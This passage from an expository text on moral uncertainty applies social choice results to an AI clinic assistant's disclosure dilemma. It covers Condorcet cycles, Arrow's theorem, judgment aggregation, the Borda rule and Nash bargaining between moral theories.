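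The reply depends on those limits of 10. Carr accepts that the range has no limits for a theory with no information about size, and 1 per cent of an unlimited range is still unlimited. The decision rules that remain usable would then be so permissive that they would exclude an act only if some alternative were at least as good under every theory and better under at least one. They would exclude none of the clinic's three acts, so the assistant could do any of them. Tarsney's two-stage procedure limits the problem better, because a theory that leaves options unranked can still permit or forbid them, and its influence at the final stage is limited to its credence of 0.01.

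## What the impossibility theorems rule out

In the clinic's second profile, the theories only rank the acts, so the assistant has no scores to add up. The obvious substitute is to compare the acts two at a time and, in each pair, choose the act favored by theories with more total credence. The consequentialist theory (credence 0.40) ranks Tell first, then Press, then Silent. The duty-based theory (0.35) ranks them Silent, Tell, Press, and care ethics (0.25) ranks them Press, Silent, Tell.

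| Comparison | Credence for | Credence against |
|---|---|---|
| Tell over Press | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Press over Silent | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Silent over Tell | 0.60 | 0.40 |

So Tell beats Press, Press beats Silent, and Silent beats Tell. Whichever act the assistant chooses, most of its credence is in rankings that place a particular alternative higher. This is a Condorcet cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Each of the three rankings makes sense by itself, and the cycle appears only when the assistant combines them.

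In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Jason must choose whether to hire a single mother with no other prospects, a privileged graduate with the best qualifications, or a young Black man from a poor background who has other job options. He gives credence to three moral views, and his comparisons form a cycle. MacAskill and colleagues think he should hire the young man. The three views' rankings are rotations of one another, so each candidate comes first once, second once and last once. Only Jason's credences can separate the candidates, and the view with the most credence ranks the young man first. The clinic's rankings are also rotations, so the same reasoning selects Tell, but it doesn't help with less symmetrical cycles.

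Unequal credences do little to prevent cycles. If none of three theories has half the credence, any two of them outvote the third. With credences of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the clinic's rankings would still produce the same cycle, and the theory with 0.02 would affect the result as much as either of the others. The cycle disappears only when one theory has more than half the credence, because that theory then decides every comparison by itself.

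### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps majority comparison is just a bad rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in work he did as a graduate student and published in 1951, showed that the problem is much more general. Earlier writers had studied particular voting rules. Arrow instead listed conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules could meet them all. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), and with theories in place of people, there are five:

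- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the acts from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if every theory ranks one act strictly above another, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the overall ranking of two acts depends only on how the theories rank those two.
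- No dictator: there is no theory whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the other theories' rankings.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are finitely many theories and at least three acts. Majority comparison fails the ordering condition because it can produce cycles like the clinic's.

The proof shows that a rule meeting the other four conditions must have a dictator. A group of theories is decisive if the overall ranking places one act above another whenever every theory in the group does, however the other theories rank them. Unanimity makes the group of all the theories decisive. The proof then narrows this group, keeping it decisive, until only one theory is left, and that theory is the dictator.

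The proof first shows that if a group of theories can decide the ranking of one pair of acts against the other theories' opposition, it can decide the ranking of every pair. Suppose the consequentialist and duty-based theories rank Tell above Press, care ethics disagrees, and the overall ranking puts Tell above Press. Now suppose the same two theories rank the acts Tell, Press, Silent, while care ethics puts Press first. Tell still beats Press overall, because under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) only the theories' rankings of those two acts matter. Press beats Silent because all three theories agree on that. Since the overall ranking can't contain a cycle, Tell must beat Silent. Care ethics could rank Tell and Silent either way, and by IIA the position of Press doesn't matter, so the two theories are decisive for Tell over Silent. Similar steps show that they are decisive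 for every other pair.

The clinic's second profile then shows how a decisive group shrinks. Suppose the consequentialist and duty-based theories are decisive together. Both rank Tell above Press, so Tell beats Press overall. If Silent also ranks above Press overall, the duty-based theory has prevailed against both others, since it alone ranks Silent above Press. Its power then spreads to every pair, which makes it decisive by itself. If Silent doesn't rank above Press, then Tell must also beat Silent, because it beats Press. Only the consequentialist theory ranks Tell above Silent, so it is decisive by itself. Either way, one theory is a dictator. Any decisive group with two or more members splits in the same way, so the argument works for any finite number of theories.

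The proof depends on a cyclic set of rankings being possible. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) extends the theorem to other settings and identifies cyclicity as the minimal structure that produces the impossibility. A 2023 paper by Mishra, cited in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), applies the theorem to preference training.

### Do the conditions suit theories?

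Arrow wrote his conditions for people, and some of them are less convincing when the voters are theories.

He wanted an unrestricted domain because he imagined a society choosing its rule before it knew anyone's preferences. There are 13 ways to rank three acts, counting ties, so an unrestricted domain for three theories contains 13³ = 2,197 combinations. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that requiring an unrestricted domain makes no sense for moral values, because a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way, whereas a person can change their mind about candidates. If she is right, the clinic needs a rule for only one of the 2,197 combinations.

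Hurley's objection is weaker for people building a system, because they don't know in advance exactly what their theories imply. The clinic's second profile exists because the designers decided that pressing a patient is manipulation under the duty-based theory, and they might reconsider. Some versions of Arrow's theorem also need only a single combination of rankings, if it is varied enough. These replace IIA with neutrality, which requires the rule to treat two pairs of acts alike whenever the theories divide over them in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects neutrality for people, because a rule based only on preferences can't distinguish between taking from the rich and taking from the poor. But a moral theory's ranking normally already takes poverty into account, so neutrality is harder to reject for theories.

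Szabo and Modgil show that MEC can violate even unanimity when a theory's weight varies from act to act, as it does for their firefighting robot. Suppose utilitarianism scores two acts at 10 and 9, and a duty-based theory scores them at 2 and 1, so both theories prefer the first. The robot's weights are 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for the duty-based theory on the first act, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the second. With these weights, MEC scores the first act at about 3.0 and the second at 5.8, so it chooses the second.

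Szabo and Modgil see this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses when the groups are pooled, and they don't think it is necessarily a fault. But the reversal depends on where zero falls on the duty-based theory's scale. Adding 8 to both of that theory's scores, which changes nothing on an interval scale, gives totals of 10 and 9, and the unanimous favourite wins. So unless the zero means something, the example is a better argument against weights that vary by act than against unanimity.

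Unanimity is more controversial when the voters are people than when they are theories. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that unanimity and an unrestricted domain together conflict with giving each person a private sphere in which their own preferences decide. A patient's medical record might belong to such a sphere, but there is no obvious equivalent for a theory.

The case for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) has always been weak. Arrow illustrated IIA with a candidate who dies after the votes are in, but nobody's preferences change in that example, and IIA concerns what happens when they do. Arrow also argued that nobody can observe preferences among unavailable options. Gerry Mackie replies that IIA excludes much more than those preferences. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would stop a voting rule from using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against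 George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot.

With moral theories, whether a rule should use a third act's position to compare two others depends largely on why the designers have only rankings. Care ethics ranks Silent between Press and Tell, whereas the other two theories rank Tell and Press next to each other. If care ethics distinguishes large wrongs from small ones but the designers don't know the sizes, Silent's position is some evidence that the gap from Press to Tell is large, and a rule should be free to use that evidence. If care ethics only ranks acts, there is no gap to estimate, and it is unclear why Silent's position should affect how Tell compares with Press.

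The political case for banning dictators doesn't apply to ethical theories, because a theory has no right to a say. If the credences are fixed, Gustafsson and Torpman's proposal to follow the most credible theory is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, and it meets all four of his other conditions. Someone who fully accepted those four could take the theorem as an argument for the proposal. The problem with such a rule seems to be that it wastes information. This matters far more when the most credible theory has a credence of 0.40 than when it has 0.95, but Arrow's condition treats the two cases alike.

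The ordering condition requires a full ranking, which an assistant that has to perform one act doesn't obviously need. Arrow's better argument for the condition was that a choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to it. Suppose the clinic's software compares two acts and then compares the winner with the third. It ends with Silent if it starts with Tell and Press, with Tell if it starts with Press and Silent, and with Press if it starts with Silent and Tell. Whoever sets the order of comparisons decides what happens to the patient, possibly without realising it.

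### Scores help only if they are comparable

Arrow allowed voters to submit only rankings because he thought it meaningless to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. Sen extended the framework so that each voter gives every option a number, and found that Arrow's impossibility result still holds unless the numbers are comparable between voters.

The clinic's first profile, in which the theories supply scores, shows why. The consequentialist theory gives Tell 10 and Press 3, while the duty-based theory gives Press 8 and Tell 0. If the units and zero points are arbitrary, the designers can subtract 3 from the consequentialist scores and divide by 7, so that Tell gets 1 and Press gets 0. They can also divide the duty-based scores by 8, so that Press gets 1 and Tell gets 0. The gaps of 7 and 8 are now both 1, and any other gap could be rescaled to 1 in the same way.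 With only two acts, then, scores on interval scales without a common unit show only which act each theory ranks higher. IIA requires a rule to rank each pair using the scores for that pair alone, so the rule can use only the theories' rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

A third act would provide a scale for measuring the gap between Tell and Press, since Tell's lead over Press is seven tenths of its lead over Silent. The normalising methods described earlier use such ratios, so they avoid the theorem by violating IIA. That is why adding Publish, an act nobody would choose, could switch the clinic's decision from Press to Tell.

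With a common unit, MEC meets all five of Arrow's conditions when its inputs are scores instead of rankings, but the exchange rate between theories has to be justified. If levels are comparable as well as units, other rules become possible. One, modelled on John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the worst-off, would choose the act whose lowest score from any theory is highest. In the first profile that act is Press, which never scores below 3, while Tell and Silent each get a 0 from at least one theory.

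Grades are a less demanding kind of comparison. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed that voters grade each option on a shared scale, such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible, and that the option with the best median grade wins. Arrow conceded in a 2012 interview that his framework had left this possibility out. Suppose the clinic's theories grade the acts in a way that fits the second profile:

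| Theory | Credence | Tell | Press | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.40 | good | poor | terrible |
| Duty-based | 0.35 | poor | terrible | good |
| Care ethics | 0.25 | terrible | good | acceptable |
| Weighted median | | poor | poor | acceptable |

The median is the grade at which the credence, added up from the best grade down, passes one half. Silent wins here only because care ethics calls it "acceptable". If care ethics called it "poor", all three acts would tie. The method therefore needs "acceptable" to mean the same thing under every theory, which again requires intertheoretic comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that when voters can use very different thresholds for the same grade, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again.

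### Other ways out

If the theories can't be compared, the designers can still look for cases where majority comparison of their rankings produces no cycles. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that there are no cycles when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. In the clinic's first profile, the acts can be arranged by how much the assistant discloses, from Tell through Press to Silent. The consequentialist and duty-based theories favour opposite ends, and care ethics favours the middle. Press beats Tell by 0.60 and Silent by 0.65, and Silent beats Tell by 0.60, so there is no cycle. Black's theorem requires an odd number of voters to prevent ties, and there are no ties here because no set of credences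 adds up to exactly one half. Majority comparison gives the same order as MEC without using the scores.

The second profile is different because the duty-based theory ranks Press, the middle act, last. Reordering the acts along the line doesn't help, because single-peaked rankings of three options never put the middle one last, and in the second profile each act comes last under some theory. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same point about Condorcet's original example. Some evidence suggests that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to this pattern, but designers can't expect it to do the same for ethical theories. A rule that relies on single-peaked rankings therefore leaves the assistant without an answer in exactly the cases where the theories disagree about what kind of choice it faces.

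Dropping IIA gives the assistant an answer in more cases. For example, it could break a cycle by ignoring the narrowest win. Here that is Silent's win over Tell, and ignoring it leaves the order Tell, Press, Silent. The Borda rule, which gives options points according to rank, also lets the position of third options affect how two options compare.

*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) defends this way out. MacAskill thinks IIA begs the question against the Borda rule, and he replaces it in Arrow's theorem with a more plausible condition, contraction consistency. Roughly, removing an act that wasn't going to be chosen should not change the choice. On the second profile, every rule that follows the majority when two acts are left violates even this condition. If the rule chooses Tell from all three acts, removing Press makes Silent the winner. If it chooses Press, removing Silent makes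 Tell the winner. If it chooses Silent, removing Tell makes Press the winner.

MacAskill accepts the violation for two reasons. Rules that break contraction consistency are open to tactical voting, in which voters gain by misreporting their preferences (the subject of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, discussed later). This is a serious problem in elections but not among theories. He also thinks the strength of a claim can properly depend on the alternatives. Suppose curing many broken arms is better than curing one person of AIDS, and curing an enormous number of headaches is better than curing the broken arms, but no number of headaches outweighs the AIDS patient. With all three options available, someone who holds this view should cure the broken arms. If the AIDS patient can no longer be helped, they should cure the headaches.

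The medical example makes it plausible that the available options sometimes matter, but it doesn't show that they matter in the way a particular voting rule implies. MacAskill's defence also doesn't address a practical difficulty for AI systems. A program has to generate the list of acts, which may be long or oddly divided, and under a rule that violates contraction consistency, the result can depend on options the program included by accident.

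Another option is to weaken the requirement on the overall ranking, so that "strictly better than" must be transitive but "tied with" need not be. Allan Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions still hold, this permits only oligarchies. In an oligarchy, a group of voters prevails when all its members agree, and any member can stop an act from ranking strictly above one that the member prefers. If all three of the clinic's theories belong to the group, every pair of acts in the second profile ties, because the three theories don't all agree on any pair. The ties prevent a cycle, but they leave the assistant with no guidance.

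A lottery always gives guidance. If credence sets the odds, Tell has a 0.40 chance, Silent 0.35 and Press 0.25. More refined methods, such as maximal lotteries, set the odds from the majority comparisons. The objection to all of them is that they might treat two patients in identical circumstances differently, and a patient whose secret was revealed would be owed a better explanation than that the choice was random.

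Learning an aggregation rule from data doesn't avoid these trade-offs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews systems that learn such rules. Their designers can build conditions into a network's structure or penalize violations during training, but An and Du warn that the penalties may fail undetected. A learned rule that takes in only rankings must still break at least one of Arrow's conditions, and its designers may not know which one or when.

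### Verdicts with reasons

So far the theories have only ranked acts, but people usually expect reasons for a moral verdict. Suppose everyone agrees that the clinic's assistant should disclose the infection exactly when the danger to the partner is grave and the patient's confidence may be broken in an emergency. The consequentialist theory accepts both conditions. The duty-based theory accepts that the danger is grave but holds that promises of confidence are binding even in an emergency. Care ethics would allow a breach in an emergency but doesn't count this infection as one.

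| Theory | Credence | Grave danger? | May break confidence? | Disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.40 | yes | yes | yes |
| Duty-based | 0.35 | yes | no | no |
| Care ethics | 0.25 | no | yes | no |
| Credence for yes | | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Each theory is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another. The verdicts are that the danger is grave, that the confidence may be broken, and that the assistant should not disclose.

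Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. Suppose a court must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. With three judges, a majority may accept each of these claims while only one judge accepts both and so would find the defendant liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, argue that the problem affects any group that has to form connected judgments, and they call it the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars were puzzled that voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion give different results. List and Pettit draw the more general lesson that consistent individuals can produce an inconsistent group. Mongin (2012) insists on distinguishing the two problems.

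List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem applies when two or more voters judge at least two separate claims, the conjunction of those claims, and the negation of that conjunction. No rule for combining their judgments can guarantee a result that is complete, consistent and closed under logical consequence while also meeting three conditions. The conditions are that the rule accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments (universal domain), treats the voters as interchangeable (anonymity), and decides each claim only from the votes on that claim, in the same way for every claim (systematicity).

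The clinic example shows the main idea of the proof. One pair of theories accepts that the danger is grave, a second pair accepts that the confidence may be broken, and a third pair rejects disclosure. If any two theories can always outvote the third, the group accepts three verdicts that can't all be true. To avoid this, one theory must prevail over the other two on one of these questions, and systematicity then requires it to prevail over them on every question. Anonymity rules this out because it requires all theories to count equally.

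The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the clinic, where the credences are unequal. It requires anonymity, which a companion paper by List and Pettit describes as giving all votes equal weight, and a rule weighted by credence isn't meant to do that. But the contradiction in the table still appears with unequal weights, and a systematic rule can remove it only by letting one theory overrule the other two on everything. Later results, including those that *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) builds on, replace anonymity with a condition against dictators.

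### Premises or conclusions

The usual remedy is to give up systematicity. The clinic can use a premise-based procedure, which pools the judgments about danger and confidence and then derives the conclusion from them, so the assistant tells the partner. If it instead uses a conclusion-based procedure, which pools only the verdicts on disclosure, the assistant keeps the secret.

A premise-based procedure produces a decision along with reasons that the assistant can give when the patient asks. But it can impose a decision that everyone opposes. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each claim, so the premise-based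 procedure imposes the sacrifice, which violates unanimity about the conclusion. The outcome also depends on which claims the designers choose to call premises.

The conclusion-based procedure respects the workers' unanimous opposition but leaves them without a shared explanation for it. In the clinic, the combined credence of 0.60 against disclosure comes from two theories with incompatible reasons. If the assistant has to explain its silence, it can't say that the danger is minor or that confidences are absolute, because it gives each claim less than half its credence. The lack of shared reasons matters more when a group has to be consistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes to cut taxes in January and to raise defence spending in June. Those votes limit what it can consistently decide in September, when it votes on whether to cut other spending.

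If the claims are factual, the two procedures also differ in how often they make each kind of error. Suppose three doctors each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about each of two premises, with independent errors. When both premises are true, the premise-based procedure reaches the right conclusion about 61 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based procedure about 49 per cent. When only one premise is true, disclosure would be wrong, but the premise-based procedure still discloses about 17 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based procedure about 11 per cent. A clinic that fears wrongful disclosure more than wrongful silence therefore has some reason to vote on conclusions. This reasoning doesn't apply to the question of whether a confidence may be broken, since nobody knows how reliable a moral theory is.

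The clinic could also accept a claim only if every theory accepts it, and otherwise treat it as false. The results would always be consistent, but any theory could block disclosure. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting also gives consistent results if the voters can be arranged in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of equally weighted voters, the majority then always agrees with the voter in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. The clinic can't rely on this result because its theories can't be arranged in such a line.

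The clinic could also require more than two thirds of the credence before the assistant accepts or rejects a claim. The assistant could then never accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Less than a third of the credence would oppose each of those three verdicts, so at least one theory would have to hold all three, which no consistent theory can. But the assistant would accept only that the danger is grave, which has 0.75 of the credence, and would reach no decision about disclosure.

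The required majority grows with the number of premises. When an act is acceptable only if it satisfies all ten principles on a list, ruling out a contradiction takes more than ten elevenths of the vote on each question, or about 91 per cent. If ten equally weighted judges each think the act violates a different one of the principles, 90 per cent of them think it satisfies any given principle, but none thinks it is acceptable.

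This problem could arise when language models apply a written list of principles, if several models or people judge an answer against each principle and a program pools their verdicts. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such systems produce this kind of contradiction. Researchers could test this fairly simply by asking each judge to assess the answer against every principle and as a whole, then counting how often the pooled verdicts on the principles conflict with the pooled verdict on the answer.

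## Voting, bargaining and parliaments of theories

Designers who doubt that ethical theories can be measured in a common unit can use a political procedure instead of adding up scores. Newberry and Ord point out that the simpler rules can already be seen as procedures in a parliament where each theory has seats in proportion to its credence. Following the most credible theory is like giving the largest party absolute power. Choosing the act most likely to be permissible resembles approval voting, where members vote for every act they can accept and make no deals. MEC resembles a vote in which members score each act on a shared scale. Other parliaments are possible, including some in which members negotiate.

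### Following the favourite

Philosophers call the first of these rules My Favourite Theory. It selects Tell in the clinic's first profile, but its choice can change when someone divides a theory into versions. Gustafsson and Torpman's way of counting theories stops arbitrary divisions from changing the result, but it can require someone like Tracy to follow a theory in which she has only 2 per cent credence.

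MacAskill and colleagues discuss Gustafsson's later suggestion to group together the theories that can be compared, find the group with the most credence, and apply MEC within it. In the clinic, the outcome then depends on which theories can be compared. If the consequentialist theory can be compared with care ethics, their group has 0.65 of the credence and Tell wins. If instead the duty-based theory can be compared with care ethics, their group has 0.60 and Press beats Silent by 5.3 to 4.5. If no two theories can be compared, every group contains one theory and the counting problem returns.

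My Favourite Option, the rule that picks the act most likely to be permissible, avoids the counting problem but ignores how theories rank the options below first place. MacAskill and colleagues show why this matters, even when theories only rank acts, with the example of Julia, a judge who is confident that the defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. A retrial would probably avoid the riot and end in an acquittal. Julia has 0.35 credence in a view that ranks the options, from best to worst, as convict, retry, acquit; 0.34 in one that ranks them retry, acquit, convict; and 0.31 in one that ranks them acquit, retry, convict. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both select conviction. A retrial seems clearly better, because every view ranks it first or second and the credence in the view that ranks it first is only 0.01 lower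 than the credence in the view that favours conviction.

### Counting places

The Borda rule uses each theory's full ranking. Each theory gives an act one point for every act it ranks lower. The act's score is the sum of these points, weighted by the credence in each theory. In Julia's case, a retrial gets 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70.

In the clinic's first profile, Press comes second under the consequentialist and duty-based theories and first under care ethics. It wins with 0.40 + 0.35 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.25 points, against 0.95 for Silent and 0.80 for Tell. MEC also chooses Press, but this rule does so without using the scores. The rule also breaks the cycle in the second profile, where Tell wins with 1.15 points, against 0.95 for Silent and 0.90 for Press.

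The second result is easier to see in head-to-head comparisons. Ranking acts by Borda points gives the same order as adding up their head-to-head margins, with losses counted as negative. Tell beats Press by 0.50 and loses to Silent by 0.20, for a total of +0.30. Silent's total is −0.10 and Press's is −0.20. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to a tennis tournament in which one player beats everybody, but only in tiebreakers, while another narrowly loses to that player and beats the rest easily. The Borda rule favours the second player, which they admit isn't obviously right.

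Many voting theorists would favour the first player because they prefer Condorcet methods, which always choose an option that beats every other option head to head, if there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because raising one's credence in a moral view can change the choice to an option that view ranks lower. In their example, Jane is a military commander who has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb an ammunition factory, arm her soldiers heavily, or go in moderately armed. She divides her credence among five moral views. One popular Condorcet method selects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, which in her case is heavy arms. Jane then hears new arguments for the strictest of the five views, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now selects bombing the factory, which that view ranks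 below heavy arms.

Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet method can fail in this way once there are enough options. The Borda rule can't, because extra credence in a theory always adds more points to the acts it ranks higher. In Jane's case, the Borda choice moves from bombing the hospital, which the strictest view ranks last, to heavy arms, which it ranks second. This is a good argument for rules that award points by rank, since more credence in a theory should not lead to an act it ranks lower. But a rule that gives 10, 3 and 0 points for the three places, instead of Borda's 2, 1 and 0, would also avoid the problem. To single out Borda's equal steps, MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called cancellation, under which all the acts tie if, for every pair, a person's credence is evenly split over which is better.

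Tarsney's main objection is that the rule implicitly turns rankings into scores by assuming those equal steps. He argues that this is arbitrary unless theories that seem only to rank acts have hidden scores behind their rankings. In the second profile, for example, theories with 0.60 of the credence rank Silent above Tell, yet Tell wins because the consequentialist theory puts it two places above Silent, while the other two theories put Silent only one place above Tell. That difference can justify choosing Tell only if two places are, on the whole, a bigger gap than one.

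Equal steps are a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing else about the theories, but only if the theories have hidden scores. MacAskill and colleagues' defence of cancellation seems to support Tarsney here. Suppose someone is evenly split between a view that ranks three acts A, B, C and one that ranks them C, B, A. Under cancellation all three tie, although a cautious person might prefer B, which is never worst. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people who should be neutral about risk when theories supply scores should also be neutral when theories supply only rankings. But neutrality about risk is an attitude to amounts, which a ranking alone doesn't contain.

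Tarsney's alternative is a Condorcet method called the uncovered set. It excludes an act only if some other act beats it head to head and also beats every act that the excluded one beats. In the first profile this leaves only Press, which beats both of the others. In the second profile it excludes nothing, because the three acts form a cycle. The method assumes less about the theories than the Borda rule does, but in the second profile the clinic still has to choose among the three acts by some other means.

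### Near-copies

The Borda rule has a more practical problem, which is that its result can depend on how finely someone divides up the options. Suppose the software that lists the clinic's acts adds a fourth, Late Silence, in which the assistant keeps the secret but answers the patient's unrelated question a minute late. Every theory ranks it just below Silent. In the second profile, the points change as follows:

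| Act | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Tell | 1.15 | 1.55 |
| Press | 0.90 | 1.55 |
| Silent | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Late Silence | | 0.95 |

The assistant now keeps the secret because someone listed a slightly worse way of keeping it. Silent gains a full point by ranking above its copy under every theory. Tell gains only 0.40, because only the consequentialist theory ranks it above Late Silence. (Near-identical answers cause related trouble in the reward models used for preference training.)

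MacAskill and colleagues discuss the problem for exact copies, using an example from Graham Oddie. A bystander near a runaway train must choose whether to do nothing, divert it with a switch, or push a man into its path, and the Borda rule favours the switch. But if the switch can go left or right, with the same result, the rule favours doing nothing. They fix this by giving every act a size, which they call a measure, with the sizes summing to 1. An act's score from a theory becomes the total size of the acts ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. Splitting an act in two also splits its size, so the rule favours the switch however many ways it can move.

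The repair also works in the clinic if the copies are exact. If Tell, Press and Silent each have a size of one third, Tell scores 0.10, Silent −0.03 and Press −0.07. Adding Late Silence, which ties with Silent under every theory and takes half of Silent's size, changes none of these scores, so Tell still wins.

Dividing an option's size among its copies fails for near-copies. If every theory ranks Late Silence strictly below Silent, Silent's score rises by the size of Late Silence. If Late Silence gets half of the original third, it adds 0.167, which raises Silent to 0.133, ahead of Tell at 0.10. MacAskill and colleagues say that it makes no difference whether the size is divided evenly, which is true for exact copies. Here, however, Silent wins if the near-copy takes more than 40 per cent of the original size and loses if it takes less, so whoever assigns the sizes can decide whether the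 partner is told about the infection. Tarsney also doubts that any natural way of assigning sizes would keep irrelevant facts about a situation from affecting the answer.

The designers could treat near-copies as exact ties, but when theories only rank acts, the designers can't tell a tiny difference from a large one. They could also delete any act that some other act beats under every theory. This removes Late Silence, but not a copy that care ethics ranks just above Silent and the other two theories rank just below it. With that copy included, Silent still wins under the ordinary Borda rule, by 1.70 to 1.55. The uncovered set handles the original case better. It excludes Late Silence because Silent beats both Late Silence and Tell, the only act that Late Silence beats. The other three acts remain, as before.

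### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, borrow a different tool from economics. Imagine that each theory has a negotiator, who judges any proposed agreement by that theory's scores. If the talks fail, some fallback happens, and no negotiator will accept an agreement that is worse than the fallback. Let *d*(*t*) be the fallback's score under theory *t*. The solution, which comes from the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the act *a* that maximises

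N(*a*) = Π [*t*(*a*) − *d*(*t*)]^*c*(*t*).

The formula raises each theory's gain over the fallback to the power of that theory's credence, then multiplies the results together. The available acts include lotteries, such as a 30 per cent chance of Tell and a 70 per cent chance of Press.

The formula needs no exchange rate between theories. Doubling all of a theory's scores doubles its gain from every act, which multiplies every N by the same factor and leaves the winner unchanged. Adding a constant to a theory's scores has no effect, because the fallback's score changes by the same amount. Splitting a theory into identical versions also makes no difference, because the versions' powers add up to the original's. However, each theory's scores must make sense for gambles, so the rule works on the clinic's first profile but not the second.

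Bargaining between theories needs a fallback, the outcome if they fail to agree, and choosing one is the hard part. In a wage negotiation, the fallback is whatever would actually happen if the talks failed, such as a strike. Theories have no equivalent, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no compelling way to choose a fallback for them. They suggest that each theory could get the lowest score it gives to any available act, or that a lottery weighted by credence could pick one theory for the assistant to follow (a "random dictator"). They also suggest a fallback fixed in advance, such as doing nothing.

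Under the random dictator, the assistant has a 0.40 chance of telling, 0.35 of staying silent and 0.25 of pressing. The consequentialist negotiator can therefore expect 0.40 × 10 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.75 points if the talks fail. The same sum for the other theories gives these floors:

| Theory | Credence | Tell | Press | Silent | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.40 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 4.75 |
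| Duty-based | 0.35 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Care ethics | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 3.9 |

Press won under MEC, but it gives the consequentialist negotiator a score of 3, which is below its floor of 4.75. Tell and Silent also leave at least one negotiator below its floor. A lottery between Tell and Press can satisfy all three. If the chance of Tell is *p*, the consequentialist score is 3 + 7*p*, which reaches its floor when *p* is 0.25. The duty-based score is 8(1 − *p*), which stays at or above its floor of 5.5 until *p* is 0.3125. Care ethics is above its floor for every *p* between 0.25 and 0.3125. Nash's formula gives a *p* of about 0.28, so the assistant should tell the partner about 28 per cent of the time and otherwise press the patient.

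If the fallback is each theory's lowest score, the floors are all 0 and the chance of Tell falls to one in seven. If the fallback is doing nothing, which here means Silent, the duty-based floor is 10. No other act scores 10 under that theory, so the duty-based negotiator can veto everything else and the assistant keeps the secret. The scores and credences are the same in both cases. The designers have avoided choosing an exchange rate between theories, but they still have to choose a fallback, which is just as hard to justify and can affect the outcome as much.

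If the fallback is badly chosen, adding an inferior act can again change the result. Suppose Publish is added back, with its scores of −1, −20 and −20, and the fallback is the lowest score of any available act under each theory. The floors then drop to those numbers, and the chance of Tell rises from 14 per cent to about 96 per cent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the lowest scores only from acts on the Pareto frontier, which are those where no alternative does better under one theory without doing worse under another. Publish isn't on the frontier, so adding it changes nothing. They note that variance normalisation could use the same restriction, so bargaining has no advantage over it here.

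Bargaining also tends to favour acts that do reasonably well under every theory. The logarithm of N is the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, so an extra point for a theory adds less to it when that theory has already gained a lot. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test this with the example of James, who has money for charity and is torn between a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare. On both theories, the last pound does as much good as the first. Under MEC, he therefore has no reason to split the money. Under Nash's formula, with the lowest scores as the fallback, he should split it in proportion to his credences, as many people in his position want to do.

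But the formula rates splitting his donation no higher than tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner, because the expected scores are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept the coin toss. If they are right, the formula gives an attractive answer but doesn't capture why people find splitting attractive.

Bargaining does best against fanaticism. A theory can't gain influence by multiplying all its scores by a million, because the result doesn't depend on the unit each theory uses. But a theory with little credence can still win if its rival has a lot to lose from failed talks. Suppose one theory, with 0.99 credence, prefers X to Y by one point and rates the fallback 200 points below Y. A second theory, with 0.01 credence, prefers Y to X and rates the fallback no worse than X. The formula selects Y for certain,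 because the first theory's negotiator would rather lose one point than risk losing 200.

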